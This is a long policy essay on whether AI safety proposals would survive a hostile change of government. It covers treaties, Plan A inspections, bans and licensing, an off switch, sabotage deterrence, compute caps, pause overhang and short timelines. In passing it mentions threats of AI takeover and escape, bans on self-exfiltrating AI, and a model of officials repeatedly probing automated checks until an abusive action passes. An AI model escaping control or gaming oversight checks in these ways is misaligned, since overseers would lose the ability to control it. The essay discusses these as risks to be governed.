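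Reactor licensing fits Pierson's account well, since utilities have built plants around the rules and get a cap on liability in return. The coolant makers and the nuclear weapons laboratories fit it too. The pandemic office is also consistent with the account, because it gave nobody a reason to defend it. Australia's carbon price is harder to explain, since it was repealed even though the average household received slightly more than it paid. Pierson allows for this, because a policy can also mobilise its opponents. American business built much of its modern lobby in response to the regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which covered many industries at once.

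He also admits that nobody knew how common feedback was. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff found none among state policies, which suggests that it may be rare.

The designers of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 expected its clean-energy investment to win the law defenders in the places that received it, which made the law close to a deliberate test of that idea. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) put the cost of the main tax credits at $198 billion over ten years. They surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and compared people living near new projects with others in the same state. Those closest were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The surveys could have missed a small effect, though not one above about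 seven points. Governors got more of the credit, and they had also talked about the projects more than the White House had.

The companies knew where the money came from, and some politicians listened to them. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa thought the law had a good chance of surviving, and he notes that 18 House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely". But all 14 of those still in Congress voted for the 2025 budget bill to repeal the credits, according to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*. One party had passed the law and the other partly repealed it, as Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* points out. The credits also cost the Treasury money every year, so ending them helped pay for something else, which ending the ozone rules would not do.

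### Why some reforms unravel

*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) examines when policy feedback fails. Some laws give each beneficiary too little to fight for. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate aid on a dozen distressed cities, but by the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum, and none had enough at stake to save the programme.

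A reform may also leave in place the institutions its opponents can use to undo it. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it abolished the board that had protected them from competition, so they had no regulator to lobby for the old rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left Congress's procedures for granting new ones unchanged. Lobbyists and loopholes returned, even though the president's party kept the White House in 1988.

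This account fits Australia, where the carbon price passed by two votes and the mining companies remained as strong as before. It also fits the Biden order, which created no group that depended on it. Reactor licensing fits less well, because it survived both a divided House vote and an agency with conflicting jobs, a flaw Congress repaired in 1974. Patashnik and Zelizer consider such repairs important and cite Social Security as an example. Congress brought its first monthly pensions forward from 1942 to 1940 because the programme was losing support. A young AI law would probably need similar repairs, but a hostile Congress could decline to make them.

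### Promises that later governments can break

Economists treat durability as a problem of credible commitment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. A government might announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, dams are worth the money, so the government will pay for them. People expect this, so they build there despite the announcement.

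Let *x*₁ be what people do now and *π*₂ the policy the government will choose later. People choose *x*₁ partly by guessing *π*₂. By the time the government chooses *π*₂, *x*₁ is fixed, so a government that picks the best policy at that moment ignores how people's guesses about *π*₂ influenced *x*₁. This problem arises even if the government never changes and always means well. An election makes it worse because the next government may also want something different.

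Suppose a safety system would cost an AI company $100 million and save it $25 million a year in fines. If the company expects the rule to last five years, the system saves $125 million and is worth buying. If it sees a 50% chance of repeal after two years, the expected saving falls to $87.5 million, and paying the fines is cheaper. A company that pays the fines has no investment to protect and good reason to lobby for repeal. Doubts about whether a rule will last can therefore prevent the investments that would have given companies a reason to defend it.

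North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that people invest less under a rule that a monarch can easily revise than under the same rule when it is fixed. The Iran deal fits this theory best, since Iran's negotiators wanted a guarantee that no American president could give. Chinese chip buyers also plan around the next reversal in Washington. The halt to nuclear testing fits the theory less well. Every president since 1998 has been free to end it, at least under domestic law, and none has.

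### Testing the causes one at a time

**Legal form** affects how quickly a policy can end more than whether it works. The clearest evidence comes from limits on the gases called HFCs, because the legal form differed while the administration, industry and chemicals were the same. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency relaxed deadlines it had set itself but could not change the cap that Congress had written into law. Yet a statute did not save Australia's carbon price or ensure that the pandemic office was staffed, and nuclear testing stayed halted without a statute.

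Firms that profit from the rule were probably decisive in the Senate's vote on HFCs, where 21 Republicans broke with their usual position on climate. The tax credits show that profit alone is not enough. It also seems to matter that the firms are close to the party most likely to attack the rule, and that keeping the rule costs the government little. Nvidia's campaign against chip controls shows how much harder it is to keep a rule when the main company affected loses money from it.

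**Steps that are hard to undo** can protect a policy or do lasting harm. A president who wanted a full nuclear test would need two or three years to prepare it, which helps keep the halt on testing in place. But chips sold to China and published virus methods are also hard to take back, so even a short lapse in the limits on them can do permanent damage.

**Low salience** protected the 2018 export-control law and the government's voluntary guide to AI risks, but not the pandemic office, which lost its staff while few people were paying attention. Inattention seems to preserve rules that need no upkeep and to weaken bodies that need staff and money every year.

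**Several independent enforcers** should make a policy harder to neglect. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving several institutions the power to block changes can make a government's promises more credible, but whether it does depends on how partisan interests are divided. Two agencies that answer to the same president are therefore little better than one. The Montreal Protocol has enforcers with separate interests, because each member controls its own trade. Britain's courts twice made ministers rewrite their climate plans. Even with 27 national governments, the European Union postponed a large part of its AI law within about seven months once most of them wanted to.

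### Does bipartisan passage make a policy last?

Most of the durable policies in the table had support from both parties, and most of the short-lived ones did not. The votes themselves might protect a law, because politicians dislike attacking something they voted for. Or a cheap and popular policy might attract both parties at the start and few enemies later, without the votes helping it last. Weakening a bill to win more votes is worthwhile if the votes protect it, but otherwise the sponsors end up with a weaker law that is no more likely to survive.

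A large majority does not guarantee that a policy will last. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. Opponents then told pensioners, falsely, that all of them would have to pay the maximum extra premium of $800, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2, but one president's decision ended it. By contrast, nearly 80% of the state measures that barely won a referendum were still in place a century later, although voters in a referendum do not divide as neatly as parties do.

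The statistical evidence is mixed. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws passed by diverse coalitions, such as those under divided government, are less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones. But Patashnik and Zelizer cite another finding by Maltzman and Shipan, that Congress is more likely to amend a law that more members voted against. Both findings may hold, because a divided government often passes a bundle of concessions that each side later wants to revise, whereas a lopsided vote can reflect real agreement. Neither finding directly measures whether a law kept working, since amendments can also strengthen it.

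Ragusa offers a better reason to think the votes have some effect. He and Nate Birkhead examined every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than any other kind of bill. The repeals that succeeded tended to come from united parties that had just won control after a long time out of power. In his account, parties treat laws as part of their brand, so each defends its own and attacks the other's. A law that both parties passed is a less attractive target. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise credits broad coalitions for the long lives of the Clean Air Act and several energy laws. But its list contains only laws that lasted, so it cannot show how many broad coalitions produced laws that did not last.

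Bipartisan passage seems to be mostly a sign that a law had low costs and weak opposition, though it also seems to protect the law modestly. In the HFC vote, for example, the prospect of profit came before the Republican votes. The protection is probably greatest when the people who would later have to lead a repeal voted for the law or signed it.

### How far eight cases can settle the matter

The table's fifteen rows are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes, which can be present or absent in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The rows are also far from independent, because Donald Trump's second term accounts for the end of the Biden order, the empty pandemic office, the second exit from Paris and the nuclear regulator's loss of independence. Any apparent pattern in which policies last may therefore partly reflect one president. All the AI policies except the 2018 statute behind the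 chip controls are less than five years old. The table includes its cases because they resemble AI safety plans or are well known, so they are weak evidence about the average policy.

One office that was created by statute but left empty is enough to show that a statute does not guarantee a working policy. A long halt to testing that no statute required also shows that a policy can last without one. Ranking the reasons policies last would require studying many more of them, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

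### The case against lock-in

A durable rule may be wrong. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. For example, a limit on training computation could eventually burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need less computation. *Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) describes the same trade-off in climate policy, where a firm promise encourages investment but makes it harder to respond to new information or changes in what people want.

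The democratic objection to a long-lasting rule is that what people want may change. A twenty-year rule would bind some voters who were not yet born when legislators passed it. Supporters can reply that legislators could still lift an unnecessary pause late, but nobody could reverse a catastrophe that followed from ending a necessary one. That reply is strong if the danger is as they describe it, but later voters may dispute that.

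A later government could also misuse the systems it inherits. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions and adds standard checks to keep those decisions lawful. The checks expose blatant abuse, but a later government's officials can also use them to learn which actions will pass, and can keep revising a doubtful action until it does.

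If each attempt has a chance *q* of passing and lasting long enough to do harm, and officials make *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*MN*). With *q* at 0.1%, ten attempts at each of 100 points give a 63% chance, and one attempt at each gives about 10%. The numbers are illustrative and the model has not been tested against real governments, but it shows why Peterson wants to limit how often officials can try. He would also separate the people who evaluate an action from those who carry it out, and make it quicker to challenge and reverse abuses. He finds that good records help, but they do not solve the problem on their own.

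Peterson writes about governments using AI rather than regulating it, but an AI licensing agency would have some of the same features. A president could learn which reasons for refusing a licence the courts accept, then use those reasons to refuse one to a company that had criticised the government. In Peterson's model, a later, better government only partly dismantles what it inherits, because rebuilding is expensive. Machinery that is hard to remove therefore also stays available to the next bad government.

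### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) distinguishes ordinary sunsets from conditional ones, which depend on an evaluation of the law. Both kinds give voters a regular chance to correct a mistake, but they also reverse the usual advantage of durable policies. In the US Senate, 41 members can normally block a law's repeal, but when a law is due to expire, 41 members can block its renewal. Congress could soften this by guaranteeing a renewal vote that needs only a simple majority, though a new majority opposed to the law could then end it.

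Scheduled reviews carry less risk because the rule stays in force while people argue about it. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels and Britain's climate committee work this way. But a review can achieve little if nobody has the power to act on it. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's AI law every year, but only the legislature can make them.

Automatic triggers change a rule when a specified event occurs. They suit AI because legislators cannot know in advance when a limit will become obsolete, and a later government cannot delay the change just by doing nothing. Choosing the right event is difficult. India's 1998 nuclear tests ended the legal ban on American testing, although they had no bearing on whether American warheads needed testing. An AI law could instead relax its limits once independent evaluators had confirmed that a particular safety method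 worked. Companies and politicians would then pressure the evaluators, so the law would have to protect their appointments and budgets as carefully as the limits.

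## Which AI safety strategies survive a change of government

Suppose the United States adopted one of the main AI safety proposals, then elected a president who had campaigned against it but whose party held fewer than 60 Senate seats. Depending on the proposal, the new president could end it in a day, weaken it over a year, or have very little to undo. The proposals that would best survive such a president are mostly not the ones that would provide the most safety while in force.

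### Agreements with other governments

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would place the greatest demands on later governments, because it has no end date. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the treaty's limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Better algorithms could make models more dangerous without larger runs, so the treaty would also ban some AI research. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to catch violations.

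A president hostile to the treaty could give notice of withdrawal on the first day in office and be out twelve months later. Long before then, the president could stop enforcing the domestic laws that implement it. The research ban would probably weaken first, since foreign inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can learn what a few dozen scientists are working on.

The draft tries to guard against exits by keeping limits on states that leave and letting other members act to stop them from building superintelligence. That might restrain a small country, but against the United States it would mean sanctioning or sabotaging a nuclear power. If the United States left, the treaty's remaining protection would depend on how much risk China and the other members were willing to take. The treaty therefore needs support from both Republicans and Democrats, first to ratify it and then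 to keep the United States in it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

Finke proposes starting with a fixed period, after which members would raise the limit on computing power in steps as they met conditions set by a new organisation. An end date makes the agreement easier to accept, but Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing for larger runs, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. Negotiators could at least avoid a period that ends just after an American inauguration, when a new president has the most freedom and the least experienced staff.

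A hostile president could leave Finke's agreement in four months, or stay in and appoint delegates who would write lenient conditions. The second option would attract less attention. In judging conditions, Finke ranks how well they track the real level of risk first, national sovereignty second, and ease of verification third. Verification should probably rank higher in an agreement that has to survive elections, because a new government could claim that the world has already met a vague condition.

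Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, relies less on law. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side could inspect. The planners think they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each government could also destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own if it did.

Inspections of this kind can catch a government that cheats in secret. A newly elected president would more likely break the agreement openly, by sending the inspectors home and telling American companies to ignore the shared ceiling on capabilities. The president could do this within a week, without a vote. China would notice at once and have to decide whether to give up its own data centres to destroy America's, over a president who might be gone in four years. The president might reasonably guess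 that China would hesitate.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how each side could watch and threaten the other's chips but contains no real procedure for making decisions together. After an election, a new government that wanted to renegotiate the deal would have no agreed way to do it. Friedman doubts that an alarmed president could bind the country to a decade-long regime at all. Plan A therefore needs support from both political parties as much as a formal treaty does.

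Unlike the other agreements, Plan A has an intended end point. Alexander gives two reasons to reach it within a decade or two, besides the risk that the deal collapses. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years, and better hardware would eventually make inspection useless. Around 2040, the planners would give the final say over powers such as nuclear weapons to AI systems they had come to trust, while elected leaders kept control of ordinary policy. Later elections could not undo this arrangement, which is reassuring only if the systems deserve that trust.

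### Bans, licences and an off switch

*A Narrow Path* proposes national laws that would ban superintelligence for twenty years. It would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the computers they run on. A regulator would license powerful models that the bans didn't cover. The United States holds five presidential elections in twenty years. Under the simple formula used earlier, a law with a 10% chance of reversal at each change of party would have a 74% chance of surviving all five. With a 50% chance of reversal, that falls to 18%. The plan needs support from both parties to pass its laws and to keep officials enforcing them.

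A flat ban gives a hostile president less room to weaken the policy than a licence does. The president could tell prosecutors to ignore the ban, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. A company that broke the ban during a friendly four-year term could therefore be charged under the next administration, unless it had obtained a pardon. Company lawyers would take that risk seriously. However, prosecution would not help if the company had already built something that nobody could control.

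An administration hostile to licensing can replace the licensing agency's leaders with people who approve every application. Companies would still have to apply, so the government would keep some record of what they were building. More of the policy would survive if the statute named a test that every model had to pass, although the test would soon be out of date. A licensing law would probably need votes from both parties to pass. Their continued support would help, but it could not force an unwilling agency to refuse anyone a license.

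RAND advises keeping options open while nobody knows how AI will develop. Barnett and Scher propose a concrete version called an off switch, in which a government builds the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development before deciding whether to use them. They think this should be uncontroversial, and even a president who dismissed the risk of extinction might want to be able to shut down a data centre that terrorists were misusing.

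Bipartisan support would help here and should be easier to win. But the empty pandemic office shows that a capacity can lapse when nobody needs it that year. Under a hostile president, the inspectors' posts could be vacant within months. Any controls built into the hardware would still be of some use to the next government, as would a register of chips if it was not too out of date.

### Threats and company promises

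Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. China's threat of sabotage restrains the United States whichever president Americans elect, so the strategy depends little on support from both parties.

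The strategy requires each side to remain able to see and reach the other's projects. Barnett and Scher note that security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. A new president could upset that balance just by ordering companies to protect their data centres better, even without intending to end deterrence. The strategy is the most likely on the list to survive a change of government, but it is also one of the most dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium, while they rate both risks as low for an off switch followed by a halt.

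Voluntary action by companies needs even less from the state. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limits on how companies use their chips. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then shift chips from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In the paper's example, the share of computing power used for improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%.

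A new president could not revoke a voluntary agreement among AI companies to hold back their products, but could still weaken it. Such an agreement exposes the companies to an antitrust case, which could frighten them even if the Justice Department didn't win. The administration could also steer government contracts towards a developer that refused to join. Support from both parties would help protect the agreement from such pressure. Competition is probably a larger threat, because one company's defection would give the others a reason to follow, even without a change of government.

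| Proposal | What must stay in force | Fastest serious damage | Safety left after a year | Support from both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Limits on training and research; inspections | Ignore the research ban at once; leave in 12 months | Whatever other members dare to enforce | Necessary |
| Finke's agreement | Computing limit; a body to write conditions | Leave in 4 months or appoint lenient delegates | Little after an exit | Necessary |
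| Plan A | Inspections and a shared ceiling | Send inspectors home in the first week | Depends on China's threat | Necessary |
| *A Narrow Path* | National bans and licences | Refuse to prosecute | Some, from fear of later charges | Necessary |
| Licensing | An agency willing to refuse | Replace its leaders and rush approvals | Records, and any test fixed by statute | Necessary to pass, then helpful |
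| Off switch | Chip register and trained staff | Leave posts empty | Hardware controls and ageing records | Helpful |
| Threatened sabotage | Ability to see and reach rival projects | Hide or harden data centres | Most of it | Nearly beside the point |
| Company limits | The companies' agreement; auditors | Threaten an antitrust case | What each company would do anyway | Helpful |

### When a pause ends early

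Ending a pause may be worse than returning to the old path, a problem the other proposals mostly avoid. During a pause, developers can't train larger models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this stored-up potential, called an overhang, at once.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the stock of AI chips normally doubles each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6 a year. Then a two-year pause stops large training runs. Chips keep doubling, but algorithms become only 1.5 times as efficient each year because researchers cannot test their ideas at full scale. Over the two years, effective computing power still grows by a factor of (2 × 1.5)² = 9.

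Growth by a factor of nine would normally take about 15 months, so the two-year pause has gained only about nine months. Developers can also make the whole jump in one training run, without the intermediate models in which researchers would have seen what was going wrong.

There are several good replies to the overhang argument. In the example, models would still be less capable after the pause than without it, because two normal years would have brought a 36-fold increase. Safety researchers would also get the full two years to work, not just nine months. Investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for training. A pause could also cover chip production. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the jump would shrink to 1.5² = 2.25 times, and the pause would gain about 19 months. The overhang is therefore a strong argument against a pause that leaves chipmaking alone, but it is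 weaker if the pause also controls chip production.

Finke suggests that governments could also lift a pause gradually, but a president who had campaigned against the pause would be the least likely to do that. The overhang also raises the reward for ending the pause, because the country could immediately make a large advance. Gan's model suggests that rivals could also catch up faster by then. Plan A adds another risk because it would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies reach the frontier. If the deal collapsed, those companies would restart from about the same point, and none would have a large enough lead to slow down for safety.

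A pause works only while its ban on large training runs is in force. If the ban rests on emergency executive action, the next president can end it on their first day in office. Its lasting benefit is then the time it gained, minus the overhang, which is the ground developers quickly make up using chips and algorithms that accumulated during the pause. Support from both parties is useful for a pause of a few months within one presidency and necessary for a longer one.

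Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been sceptical of a general halt to AI development. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that authoritarian governments would carry on if democracies stopped. He thought a modest slowdown was possible if democracies first denied those governments chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies enough of a lead to build AI more carefully. That requires export controls to last, and they have changed with tariff talks and lobbying as well as elections.

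### If the decisive years are close

Elections would matter much less if the decisive events came before the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029. The case for expecting that became considerably stronger in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

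Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

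If these forecasts are right, the important decisions will fall to Donald Trump and the Congress that takes office in January 2027, or at the latest to the next president. The priority would then be to persuade the people in power now. A law designed to last twenty years would be a distraction, and so would much of the evidence about what happens after five elections.

But the forecasts have changed a great deal in a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. At that point, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of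 the speed-up that the group now thinks had happened by November.

Lifland and Kokotajlo are careful forecasters who publish their mistakes, and their latest change responds to real evidence, but their record gives some reason to plan for slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. A safety plan that works only if the decisive year is 2027 would be inadequate if that year turned out to be 2032.

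The short-timelines argument also has a problem, because a slowdown that works delays the decisive years and so puts more elections before them. If dangerous AI were 14 months away in January 2027 and governments halved the pace of development, it would arrive after 28 months, in May 2029, more than three months into the next presidency. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on computing for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough, and want to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A, which would have to last until 2040.

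So the short-timelines argument works for someone who expects the slowdown to fail, or who needs only a few months of extra caution at a critical moment. Anyone who hopes to delay superintelligence by years has to plan for successor governments, and haste makes that harder. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. A government in a hurry will use executive orders and private deals with companies, which are the measures a successor can drop most easily.

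### Allied governments and China

American elections are the most dangerous for these plans, but elections elsewhere also pose a risk. Over ten years, nearly every democracy in Finke's scenario would change its government at least once. Most of those changes would matter little, because few of the countries have a frontier developer, and the United States and China could put pressure on any country that left. The exceptions are countries that supply the chip industry. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each had an independent 10% chance of dropping out over a decade, the chance that all four stayed would be 66%.

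Dutch export controls on chipmaking machines have survived a change of government, which is encouraging. In 2023 Mark Rutte's coalition, which had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, began to require export licences for some of its older ones. Geert Wilders's far-right party then became the largest in a new coalition, which extended the requirement to more machines in September 2024. However, both governments faced the same American pressure, so this does not show what a Dutch government would do without that pressure. A strategy that relies on allies may still depend mostly on who is president of the United States.

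China's policies can change suddenly even though no election can put an opponent in power. Its government kept strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, less than two months after Xi Jinping had defended them at a party congress. Xi is 73 and has no named successor, and the legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. Foreign governments cannot plan for the date when Xi dies or falls ill as they can for an American inauguration, and nobody knows what his successor would think of a deal he had signed.

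Some Chinese aims would probably outlast him. Friedman notes that official policy combines support for international AI safety with strong commitments to sovereignty, development rights and home-grown technology. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat has to stay believable after the president who made it leaves office.

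Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems ready to sign a demanding AI deal. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement at a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) thought the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two sides would distrust each other for different reasons, though. A new American administration has a motive to expose any secret project that its rivals ran while in office, and officials who object to such a project know that the next administration may be more willing to listen. A Chinese leader who inherits a secret project from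 the same party has much less reason to reveal it. China would therefore worry most that the United States might openly leave the pact, while the United States would worry most that China might secretly violate it. Inspectors can do a lot about secret violations, but they cannot stop a new American president from ending the inspections.
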